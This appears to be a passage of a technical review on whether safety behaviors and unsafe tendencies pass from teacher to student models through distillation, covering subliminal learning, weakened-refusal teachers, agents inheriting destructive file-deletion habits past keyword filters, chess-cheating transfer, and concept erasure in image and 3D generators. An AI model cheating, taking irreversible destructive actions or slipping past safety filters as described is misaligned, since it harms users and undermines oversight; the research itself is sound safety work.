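A student can move closer to its teacher overall without moving closer on every behavior. Suppose the teacher's training raised one parameter by 2 and another by 1, and only the second affects refusals. If the teacher's number sequences depend only on the first, the student's step raises the first and leaves the second unchanged. The student is now closer to the teacher but refuses as often as before. The theorem guarantees that a particular trait transfers only when the teacher's whole change was a small step aimed at that trait.

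Zhang and Chen found that how much a student picks up from its teacher through unrelated data varies widely between types of image classifier. They trained a network to recognize digits and clothing, then made a teacher by training a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. With a narrow, simple network, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. Students built as convolutional networks, a standard design for images, picked up almost none of the confusion. So a shared starting point isn't enough to produce a noticeable effect.

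The theorem also covers only one training step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested training over a few hundred steps. They trained a teacher to classify digits, using a network with three extra outputs that had no meaning. They then trained a student with the same starting parameters to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

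At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of training with the direction that would improve digit reading. The two agreed slightly on 78% of the steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the component that agreed, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. Nearly all of the student's learning about digits had therefore come from a component too small to notice in any one step.

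The argument doesn't apply to models with separate origins, because their parameters don't correspond and "toward the teacher" has no clear meaning. A large model and a small one usually have separate origins, and a laboratory that copies Claude can't start from Claude's parameters. The theorem therefore gives the phone company and an unauthorized distiller no reason to expect inheritance, though it doesn't rule it out.

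### How fragile the effect is

Even with a shared start, transfer depends heavily on the details of training. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was weak with too few or too many added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually required the same system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat, in training and testing. At the best setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training.

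*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in any of three model families when training the whole model. It explains the effect by showing that the teacher's prompt works much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Prompts that no such vector can approximate don't transfer to the student. This explanation makes refusal a good candidate for transfer, because shifting a model's activations in one direction can make it refuse nearly everything or almost nothing.

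Dubiński and colleagues transferred a less trivial behavior. They steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students that learned the teacher's probabilities for sequences of numbers then tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students whose teachers were unsteered or steered in a random direction. This is strong evidence that a harmful tendency can pass through text that doesn't show it, since it's hard to see how a list of numbers could demonstrate cheating at chess.

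### Teachers with weakened refusals

König and colleagues weakened their teachers' refusals and trained the students on ordinary answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts instead of on numbers. The table shows the percentage of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests that each model complied with, and the share of the teacher's increase in compliance that transferred to the student.

| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
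|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 6 | – |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | −0.08 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 0.07 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 0.25 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 0.32 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

The table leaves out an even milder setting, where the teachers had hardly changed, so the ratio means little. Qwen's ratio there was 1.00 because the teacher and the student each complied with one more request.

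The Qwen student's compliance rises steadily with its teacher's. The Llama student's compliance barely changes until its teacher complies with nearly everything, then jumps from 5% to 25%. The 95% confidence interval for that 25% runs from 17.5% to 34.3%, well above the control student's interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's stronger safety training prevents a weak signal, but not a strong one, from changing its behavior.

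Percentages probably exaggerate this threshold, because a student that complies with 2% of requests has to change a good deal before the percentage visibly rises. Converting the table to log-odds allows for this. At the three strongest settings, the Llama student's shift is 0.22, 0.38 and 0.39 of its teacher's, while the Qwen student's rises from 0.39 at the mild setting to 0.56 at the strongest. The 0.22 is based on only three extra harmful answers. Llama still transfers less than Qwen, but the jump is much smaller than in percentages.

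The training text may also not have been free of the trait. The prompts were harmless, and the researchers discarded repetitive or broken answers, but they don't describe a filter for visible signs of weaker caution. A teacher that refuses less may also leave out warnings, or answer harmless questions that the original model would have refused. A student could learn either habit from the visible content of the text.

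König and colleagues also did not train a student on a teacher with a random shift of the same size, so any disturbance to the teacher might cause the same damage. The chess experiment included such a control and showed no sign of this, but it tested a different behavior.

Filtering training text for safety may do little to stop a student model from picking up its teacher's unsafe behavior. In *Mechanist* (2026), an unsafe teacher answered questions about laboratory work, and the students were trained only on its safe answers. They then gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for students of a regular teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that students also picked up a fondness for dolphins from faithful paraphrases of other text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text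 was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

### Destructive habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the effect in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and close accounts, then had this teacher write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files and producing reports. They threw out any plan that named a destructive tool or used a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest. They then tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a milder action.

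Students built on the same Llama model chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

Much of this increase doesn't require a destructive teacher. A control student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Another reached 6.9% after its teacher had trained on the original deletion tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Dang and colleagues explain that the training plans were short and immediately committed to one action, and that students who learn to act immediately will sometimes act destructively.

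The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting and carried out their tool calls. The two control students acted destructively first in about 5% of episodes, close to the untrained model's 3.2%, while the destructive teacher's student did so in 24.9%. That student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student. The controls make this good evidence that the destructive habit itself passed to the student.

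Dang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Llama teacher's plans, and its destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This seems to conflict with the finding that owl preferences did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which predicts transfer between models with a shared starting point and doesn't cover other pairs.

The evidence for transfer between families is thin. The three Qwen runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student became far less destructive than before. The average gain of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that the Llama control gained from random harmless tasks, and there was no Qwen control. A separate test measured how often agents chose one particular command first to change file permissions. The Qwen student's rate rose from 0% to 45%, but the researchers ran only 20 tasks, once each.

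If the habit did cross between families, the most likely reason is that the filtered plans still showed it in some form. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but at most 3 of the 400 from either control teacher. In one run, it left plans for only 22 of the 60 prompts. A student could learn something from which tasks are missing that it couldn't learn from any single plan. Missing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the plans from larger Qwen teachers and their students still became more destructive.

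The wording of the plans may matter too. A simple classifier could usually tell the destructive teacher's plans from the reversible teacher's by phrasing alone. Yet the actions in the destructive teacher's remaining plans were milder, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious. A second check by another language model removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the students remained about as destructive. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

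Plans about files and accounts resemble the test much more than number sequences do, and a student from any model family can learn from ordinary cues in wording. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City between model families. Nief and colleagues, however, found no transfer of animal preferences through numbers in Llama 3.1, the model in Dang and colleagues' main experiment. I suspect the agents learned at least partly from cues in the plans, which would not conflict with the shared-start condition.

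### Transmitting damage and transmitting safety

In these experiments, teachers mostly pass on harmful tendencies or trivial preferences. König and colleagues never tried strengthening a teacher's refusals, and their students already refused nearly all harmful requests, so a stricter teacher could hardly have raised that rate.

Under the theorem, the student's step points toward the teacher whether $\Delta$ represents damage or safety training. But safety training involves many steps, and Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened when a teacher had moved too far from the starting point it shared with the student.

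In practice, a student may pick up a teacher's weakened refusals more easily than its intact ones, for two reasons. First, training on harmless answers can erode refusals regardless of the teacher, so a strict teacher has to overcome this erosion while a weakened one adds to it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found erosion even when models repeatedly learned from their own harmless answers. Second, a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse selectively, but not to comply with everything.

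A conditional rule can pass through unrelated data, though weakly. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Dang and colleagues used a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of the behavior. They caution that this teacher's training may have been too weak.

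The reverse experiment by Askin and colleagues, in which a well-behaved teacher corrected misaligned students, comes closest to a positive result. After the students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary prompts, the rate of harmful answers fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for the Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.6% for the Qwen students. Training on the teacher's written answers also restored good behavior.

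Training on the good teacher's probabilities made students safer even when the text itself was harmful. The researchers reused 800 of the harmful answers that had originally made each student misaligned and had the good teacher supply probabilities for them. The rate of harmful answers fell to 3.3% for Llama and 0.4% for Qwen. In this study, harmful behavior transferred less completely than safety. In the Llama experiments, misaligned teachers gave harmful answers 52.1% of the time on average, and good students trained on their written answers did so 29.8% of the time.

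Askin and colleagues' result still doesn't show refusal passing through unrelated data, because they measured harmful advice and left refusals out of the count. Many of their ordinary prompts asked for advice or tutoring, so the teacher could show its good behavior openly. They report that the good teacher also worked, to differing degrees, with their other data, which included math problems. Math is a better test of unrelated data, but there too the students had been well behaved until a short course of harmful training.

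That history may explain why refusals returned so easily. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples restored the refusals that a model had lost by training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored them after training on 5,000. The refusals seem to have been dormant, so a teacher might need only a weak signal to bring them back in a student that once had them.

Other successes rely on text that shows the safe behavior. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) restores a damaged model's refusals using the original model as the teacher, but its prompts are harmful requests. Students of Dang and colleagues' reversible teacher chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. However, the filter had removed only destructive actions, so the students could copy the reversible ones.

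None of these experiments transferred intact refusal behavior to an unsafe student through text that didn't show refusals. A researcher could test this using a pretrained model with no safety training as the student and its safety-tuned chat version as the teacher, so that both derive from the same initial weights. The teacher would write only numbers, or answers to math problems with no warnings or refusals. A second student would learn from a version of the teacher with the same chat training but no safety training. If the first student then refused more harmful requests than the second, the difference would have come from the teacher's safety training.

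## Image and 3D generators trained from a safety-edited diffusion model

Developers can make an image generator safer through *concept erasure*, which edits the model to stop it producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or a particular person's face. The edited model might then serve as a critic to train a faster image model or optimize a 3D object. Whether the result also lacks the concept depends on how the edit changed the critic's predictions. When prompted for a nude figure, the critic draws something else instead of refusing, and the model trained against it may or may not learn anything from that.

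### From noise estimates to a 3D object

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced score distillation as a way to make 3D objects without 3D training data. The student is a small neural network that gives the color and density at each point in space. It is trained from random parameters for each caption, such as "a DSLR photo of a peacock on a surfboard". At each of 15,000 steps, the program renders a small picture of the object from a random camera position, adds noise to it, and has the critic, Google's Imagen diffusion model, estimate the noise.

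Let $x$ be the rendered picture, $\theta$ the student's parameters, and $\epsilon$ the random noise. The noisy picture is

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture and how much noise to include. All the possible noisy versions of one picture form a cloud, $q(z_t\mid x)$. The critic has its own distribution, $p_\phi(z_t\mid y)$, of noisy pictures that fit the caption $y$. Training tries to move the cloud to where the critic finds noisy pictures probable, by lowering the divergence

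$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\log q(z_t\mid x) - \log p_\phi(z_t\mid y)\big]$$

The average of the first term never changes, because a different picture moves the cloud without changing its size or shape. The second term depends on the critic. A diffusion model's noise estimate, $\hat\epsilon_\phi$, also shows how to make a noisy picture more probable, because

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p_\phi(z_t\mid y) \approx -\,\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)/\sigma_t$$

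Changing the student's parameters changes $z_t$ at the rate $\alpha_t\,\partial x/\partial\theta$, so the gradient of the divergence is the average of $(\alpha_t/\sigma_t)\,\hat\epsilon_\phi\,\partial x/\partial\theta$. Poole and colleagues weight each noise level by $w(t)\,\sigma_t/\alpha_t$, which cancels the fraction. They also subtract the noise that the program actually added. That noise averages zero, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes single steps less erratic. The result is the score distillation gradient:

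$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t;y,t)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\,\right]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. If the critic overestimates how much the program's noise brightened a pixel, the pixel gets darker.

Differentiating the loss that trained the diffusion model gives the same formula if one factor is left out, which is how the critic's estimate changes with the picture. That factor takes a lot of computation. Without it, the program only has to run the critic forward, and Poole and colleagues describe the model as an "efficient, frozen critic". As in on-policy distillation, the critic corrects the student's own output, and training uses the reverse divergence.

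### When the critic has lost a concept

The critic makes two estimates for each noisy picture, one with the caption and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. This is *classifier-free guidance*. With $\epsilon_y$ for the estimate with the caption and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the one without, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Balanced Score Distillation*, write the guided signal as

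$$\hat\epsilon_\phi-\epsilon = (\epsilon_\varnothing-\epsilon) + s\,(\epsilon_y-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The part in the first brackets pushes the student toward any picture that is plausible under the critic. The rest pushes it toward pictures that match the caption, with a strength set by $s$. DreamFusion's setting corresponds to $s=101$, several times the value normally used to generate ordinary images.

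If erasure has made the critic's estimate for "a nude figure" equal to its estimate for an empty prompt, the caption's part of the signal is zero, however large $s$ is. For example, suppose the program added noise of 0.50 at one pixel, and the original critic estimates 0.52 with an empty prompt and 0.47 with the caption. The signal is $0.02 + 101\times(-0.05) = -5.03$, a strong push to brighten the pixel. After erasure, both estimates are 0.52, so the signal is 0.02.

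The edited critic no longer pushes the student toward the concept, but it doesn't push the student away from it either. A student that starts from random parameters would probably become a vague, smooth shape, since Poole and colleagues found that weak guidance oversmooths objects. But if the student starts as a 3D model of a nude figure, it might stay as it is. When the program adds only a little noise, the figure is still almost clear in the critic's input, so the critic can estimate the noise accurately, and an accurate estimate leaves the figure in place. Language models used as teachers have a similar weakness once a harmful answer is under way.

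Exact equality is an idealization, because erased models generally retain traces of the concept and still draw it for some prompts. A guidance strength of 101 magnifies any difference that remains. If 1% of the original difference remains in the example, the caption's part of the signal is −0.05, which is larger in magnitude than the other part's 0.02. Random errors in individual steps also tend to cancel over thousands of steps, while a consistent trace adds up. Many optimizers, including AdamW, which Xu and colleagues use, rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradient, so a weak signal can still produce sizable updates. A 3D student might therefore recover more of an erased concept than the critic shows in its own images.

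Some erasure methods do create a push away. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which many later methods build on, trains the model to overshoot the empty prompt. As Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, describe it, the target for the concept $c$ is

$$\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where both estimates come from the original model and $\eta$ sets the size of the overshoot. With $\eta=1$, a critic that met this target exactly would give a signal of $0.02+5.05=5.07$ in the example, pushing the student away from the concept about as hard as the original critic pulled toward it. That wouldn't necessarily produce a clothed figure. The signal gives a direction to avoid but no destination.

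Other methods redirect the concept to a harmless substitute. *STAGE* (Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz, 2026) redirects "table" to "car" in a 3D generator. A critic edited this way would presumably teach the student to generate a car when given a caption for a table. So three critics could pass the same erasure test by producing no tables, and still train very different students.

Developers can also push a student away from unwanted content with a *negative prompt*, a description of what the picture should not show. One version that Xu and colleagues discuss adds a term proportional to $\epsilon_\varnothing-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{neg}}$ is the critic's estimate for the negative prompt. If erasure has made the critic give the same estimate for "nudity" as for an empty prompt, this term is zero too. A critic that still recognizes nudity may therefore be better for steering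 a student away from it. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' helpful-only language model could judge harm that it hadn't learned to avoid.

No published experiment appears to have trained 3D objects with DreamFusion's method from an erased critic and compared them with objects trained from the original critic. Most research on erasure in 3D uses a different approach. Dziekan and colleagues edit TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects directly instead of optimizing each one against a 2D critic. They know of only one earlier method for unlearning in 3D, which changes the 2D model in an image-to-3D system but not the reconstruction stage that follows it.

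Results from the 3D generator TRELLIS suggest that a constraint can also end up in the wrong part of a model. TRELLIS first determines which regions of space the object fills, then adds color, material and fine detail. Editing only the later stage failed to remove shapes such as spheres, or objects such as cats. Materials such as wood were easier to remove by editing the later stage than the earlier one.

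### Steering the critic or changing the loss

The closest thing to a direct test of score distillation uses ordinary images. In *Score Forgetting Distillation*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024) used a related form of score distillation to train a generator that makes a picture in one step, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the critic. In one version, they replaced the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a list of keywords for nudity, so the critic steered the generator away from those words. They then tested the generators on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images.

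With no safety measures, the critic produced inappropriate images 28.5% of the time. A student trained from it without steering did so 26.9% of the time, compared with 21.0% for a student trained from the steered critic. The two students' images matched their captions equally well. Since the main difference between the students was the steering, the drop of about 6 percentage points is reasonable evidence that a critic's constraint can pass through score distillation. The study gives no rate for the steered critic's own images, so it is unknown how much of the constraint's effect the student inherited.

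Chen and colleagues got a larger effect by putting the constraint in the student's loss. Their method compares two *scores*, which are the directions that would make a noisy picture more probable. One comes from the frozen critic, $s_\phi$. The other comes from a helper network, $s_\psi$, which learns to describe the student's current output. For two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\omega_t\,\big\lVert s_\phi(z_t,c_1,t)-s_\psi(z_t,c_2,t)\big\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

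where $z_t$ is a noisy version of a picture that the student made for $c_2$, and $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels. Training lowers the combination

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(c_r,c_r)+\mu\,\mathcal{L}(c_o,c_f)$$

For a concept to keep, $c_r$, the student learns to match the critic as usual. For a concept to forget, $c_f$, it learns to match the critic's score for a replacement concept, $c_o$. For example, when the caption is "Brad Pitt", the student learns to generate what the critic would generate for "a middle aged man". The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ balance the two goals.

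The critic in this method is unconstrained and can still draw Brad Pitt. The student never learns to because the developer gives the critic prompts about someone else. A celebrity detector recognized Pitt in 60.6% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 2.5% of the student's. For Angelina Jolie, the figures were 73.8% and 1.1%. On the I2P benchmark, a student trained with the forgetting loss produced inappropriate images 11.0% of the time, about half the rate of the student that had only a steered critic.

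Developers can also add the forgetting loss after distillation. Using small pictures of animals and vehicles, Chen and colleagues first trained a one-step student to generate every category, then trained it to generate cars when asked for airplanes. After about 1,500 further steps, a classifier detected no airplane in 99.5% of the pictures.

### Faster students of larger image models

Commercial image models usually generate a picture in dozens of steps. Companies distill them into student models that need only one to four steps, and often ship the students in place of the slower originals. Ziv and Sharif tested how this distillation affects safety. They gave each model 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and counted the unsafe pictures using NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts.

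Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced detectable nudity in 24.3% of its images, and its fast student, Turbo, did so in 32.3%. The rate was 25.6% for Black Forest Labs' FLUX Dev and 32.8% for FLUX SCFM, a student that Ziv and Sharif trained themselves. A second detector also found more unsafe images from both students than from their teachers. When the researchers generated five images for each prompt, FLUX SCFM produced nudity at least once for 63.9% of the prompts, compared with 55.7% for FLUX Dev.

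The training pictures can't easily explain the increase for FLUX SCFM, because Ziv and Sharif had filtered out images that scored high for sexual content. The guidance settings might explain some of it. Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX Dev with a guidance strength of 3.5 and the student with a strength of 5, each within its recommended range. Stronger guidance makes a picture follow its prompt more closely, and these prompts asked for nudity.

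The number of steps also matters. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 without distillation, its rate rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. Cutting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 28 steps to 16 raised its rate only from 24.3% to 24.9%. A fast student isn't always less safe than its teacher. Chen and colleagues' one-step student was slightly safer by their main measure.

These distillation methods differ from DreamFusion's. DreamFusion's student is a single 3D object with random starting parameters, and the critic's noise estimate directly supplies the change to each rendered picture. Turbo and FLUX SCFM are image generators that can respond to any prompt. Turbo's training combines imitation of the teacher with an *adversarial* loss, which rewards pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. FLUX SCFM learned to take one large step in place of two smaller ones. The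 frozen teacher supplied some of the training targets, and the student itself supplied the rest.

Ziv and Sharif also tested whether a student inherits safety from an erased teacher. They used an erasure method called EraseAnything to lower FLUX Dev's nudity rate from 25.6% to 8.2%, then distilled the erased model into a four-step student. The student was less safe than the erased teacher. They did not repeat the test with Stable Diffusion because its adversarial training takes too much compute.

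This shows that the constraint didn't fully carry over, but the student may still have inherited part of it. An ordinary FLUX SCFM student has a rate of 32.8%, so a student could keep much of the erasure and still be less safe than its teacher. The number of steps could again explain part of the shortfall, since the erased FLUX Dev's rate rose from 8.2% to 10.0% when it used 16 steps instead of 50.

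The test may also measure forgetting more than learning from a critic. Such students usually start as copies of their teachers, so this one probably had the erasure in its parameters before distillation began. It then trained on captioned pictures with little or no sexual content, for which an erased teacher and an ordinary one should give similar outputs. If so, the teacher's signal did little to reinforce the erasure while training gradually changed the parameters that produced it. Budathoki and colleagues' language models lost refusals in much the same way when trained on harmless data.

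Copying the edit worked better than distilling it. EraseAnything stores its changes in a small set of added parameters. Ziv and Sharif trained these parameters on the teacher, then attached them to an ordinary fast student. Of the three ways they tried to combine erasure with speed, this came closest to matching the erased teacher's safety. It requires access to the teacher, a student with the same architecture, and an erasure method that stores its changes separately.

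The remaining option was to erase the concept from the finished student. The table shows the percentage of pictures with detected nudity after each of three erasure methods. The figures in parentheses, calculated from these percentages, show the share of the model's original rate that each method removed.

| Erasure method | SD3.5 Large (teacher) | SD3.5 Turbo (student) | FLUX Dev (teacher) | FLUX SCFM (student) |
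|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 (66%) | 15.0 (53%) | 5.7 (78%) | 8.4 (74%) |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 (39%) | 29.9 (7%) | 8.2 (68%) | 16.3 (50%) |
| UCE | 18.5 (24%) | 22.5 (30%) | 21.1 (18%) | 27.8 (15%) |

Every erased student was less safe than the matching erased teacher, and Ziv and Sharif conclude that erasure is less effective on fast students. For some methods, the difference looks smaller when measured by the share of nudity removed. ESD removed almost as large a share from FLUX SCFM as from its teacher, and UCE, which edits how a model processes its prompts, removed a larger share from Turbo than from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Only EraseAnything did much worse on both students than on their teachers.

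### Why erasure weakens in fast students

Ziv and Sharif first checked whether training for speed and training for erasure push a model's parameters in opposite directions. Early in distillation, they compared the gradient of the speed loss with the gradient of ESD's loss and found that the two were nearly at right angles. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean the gradients were directly opposed, but the average stayed between −0.016 and 0.011 at every range of noise levels. They conclude that the two goals don't directly conflict.

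A small conflict between gradients could still add up over a long training run. All three averages for FLUX were slightly negative, and in Kitkana and Arora's experiment with digits, a similarly weak agreement between gradients had a large effect over a few hundred steps.

They next tested each model's fragility by making tiny changes to its noisy input and recording how much its prediction changed. Turbo was 1.8 times as sensitive as its teacher to these changes, and 2.3 times as sensitive to tiny changes in its parameters. FLUX Schnell, a fast model from Black Forest Labs whose teacher the company hasn't disclosed, was more than four times as sensitive as FLUX Dev by both measures. In a model this sensitive, a small edit to remove nudity can have large and unpredictable effects on other pictures.

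Distillation also distorts the direction that ESD relies on, the difference between the model's prediction for "nudity" and its prediction for an empty prompt. The cosine similarity of this direction was only 0.30 between Turbo and its teacher, and 0.07 between FLUX Schnell and FLUX Dev. The direction was also longer in the fast models, up to about five times as long in Schnell. Ziv and Sharif attribute much of this to guidance. A fast student learns to reproduce pictures the teacher made with guidance, so its prediction for a caption includes the exaggeration from guidance, but training never directly adjusts its prediction for an empty prompt.

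Raising FLUX Dev's guidance from 1 to 3.5 made the direction 3.6 times as long. But lowering guidance to 1 during erasure, which should have helped, made erasure less effective. The rate of nudity after EraseAnything rose from 8.2% to 13.8% in FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% in FLUX SCFM. The extra length may therefore be a side effect of distillation and not the reason erasure fails.

The diagnosis also fits some students better than others. Fragility and a distorted direction may explain why Turbo is hard to edit, but they don't readily explain why FLUX SCFM, the student in the test with an erased teacher, didn't inherit all of that teacher's erasure. FLUX SCFM was hardly more sensitive than its teacher, with ratios of 1.01 and 1.07, and its direction for nudity was much closer to the teacher's, with a similarity of 0.64. Ziv and Sharif say that their analysis isn't a complete causal account.

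The proposed remedy, DICE, erases the concept from the finished student and doesn't need the teacher. It keeps ESD's loss but trains on different noisy pictures. Other methods usually take these pictures from partway through the student's own drawing process. In a fast model, most of them come from the noisiest stages, where the model is most fragile. DICE instead has the student draw a finished picture of the concept, then mixes in a random amount of noise. A second term in the loss reduces the model's attention to the word for the concept, and a third keeps its predictions close to those it made before the edit.

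DICE lowered the rate of detected nudity from 32.3% to 3.2% for Turbo, from 23.5% to 4.6% for FLUX Schnell, and from 32.8% to 5.3% for FLUX SCFM. Training takes about five minutes on one high-end processor, and quality scores for ordinary pictures fell only slightly. Editing a fast student directly can make it about as safe as an erased teacher, at least by this measure.

The second detector gave less favorable results, still flagging 43.1% of Turbo's pictures after DICE (down from 66.5%) and 42.2% of FLUX SCFM's (down from 70.7%). Prompts designed to defeat erasure also worked fairly often. The stronger of two such attacks, which needs access to the model's parameters, produced nudity in 26.5% to 50.0% of attempts on the protected models, compared with 88% or more on the unprotected ones.

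### Unsafe edits in 3D scenes

A safety measure on a 2D model can also fail to protect a 3D scene built from its pictures. *3DEditSafe* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied EditSplat, a program that edits 3D scenes from written instructions. EditSplat renders the scene from many positions, uses a diffusion model to edit each picture, and then adjusts the 3D scene until its rendered views match the edited pictures.

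The loss compares each rendered view with a finished picture, using pixel differences and a measure of visual similarity, so the method resembles training on a teacher's written answers. It isn't score distillation, because the diffusion model's noise estimates never reach the 3D scene directly.

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 unsafe instructions for six subjects, including a bear, a dinosaur and a person's face. The unsafe content was blood, injuries or horror imagery. They compared EditSplat alone, EditSplat with safety guidance on the 2D editor, and their full method, which also penalizes unsafe content in the rendered views as the scene changes. The guidance steers the editor away from unsafe concepts during editing, so the experiment doesn't test a model from which those concepts were erased. The researchers counted a scene as unsafe if any of its rendered views was unsafe,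 and averaged the results over the six subjects.

| Method | Unsafe views (%) | Unsafe scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EditSplat alone | 34.7 | 72.2 |
| Safety guidance on the 2D editor | 35.3 | 75.6 |
| Full method | 19.0 | 38.9 |

On average, guiding the 2D editor didn't help. It cut the share of unsafe views of the bear from 23.6% to 12.2%, but the share rose from 58.6% to 64.9% for the dinosaur and from 38.7% to 48.8% for one of the people. Meng and colleagues argue that weak traces of unsafe content survive in the edited pictures, and that fitting one 3D scene to all of them makes these traces consistent from every angle. That is plausible, but the rates cover only views of the 3D scene and not the edited pictures, so it's hard to tell whether the 3D stage strengthened faint traces or the guidance failed to make the pictures safe.

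Each subject had only three to five instructions, so one or two scenes can change an average considerably. The measure of safety is also questionable. The study counted a view as unsafe if CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scored it as similar enough to a list of unsafe concepts. By this measure, EditSplat on its own produced no unsafe views of the face, even though the study shows the face with graphic injuries as an example of the problem.

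The full method has another advantage on this test because its training directly penalizes similarity to unsafe concepts as measured by CLIP. Some of its improvement may reflect better CLIP scores rather than safer scenes. Poole and colleagues raised the same concern about earlier 3D methods that used CLIP in both training and evaluation. Still, the pictures in the study show less gore with the full method, along with some visual damage. The result supports applying a constraint to the 3D scene itself, but it doesn't measure how well a 3D student inherits one from a 2D critic.

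### Erased teachers and prompts that name the concept

A student image model can inherit the erasure of a concept almost completely when its training prompts ask for that concept. In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made 12 copies of FLUX Schnell and erased one concept from each: nudity, the style of Van Gogh, or one of ten objects such as churches and parachutes. They then used on-policy distillation to combine all 12 constraints in a single student.

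The student starts as the original FLUX Schnell with a small set of added parameters. Given a prompt that names one of the concepts, it draws a picture in 12 steps. At each step, the teacher that lacks this concept receives the student's half-finished picture and makes its own prediction, and training moves the student's prediction toward it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\,\big\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t,t)-\mu_{\phi_c}(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

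Here $x_t$ is the half-finished picture at step $t$ of $T$, and $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\phi_c}$ are the next versions predicted by the student and by the teacher for concept $c$. This loss only trains the student to imitate the teacher. Unlike the loss in Score Forgetting Distillation, it doesn't specify what to draw instead of the concept, so the constraint has to come from the teacher's predictions.

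On the 4,703 prompts in I2P, the original model's pictures contained 602 exposed body parts, compared with 53 for the teacher edited to remove nudity and 66 for the student. Across seven sets of prompts, most of them designed to defeat erasure, the student's average rate of nudity was 6.1%, compared with 8.7% for the teacher. A classifier found the erased objects in 0.6% of the student's pictures and 0.8% of the teachers'.

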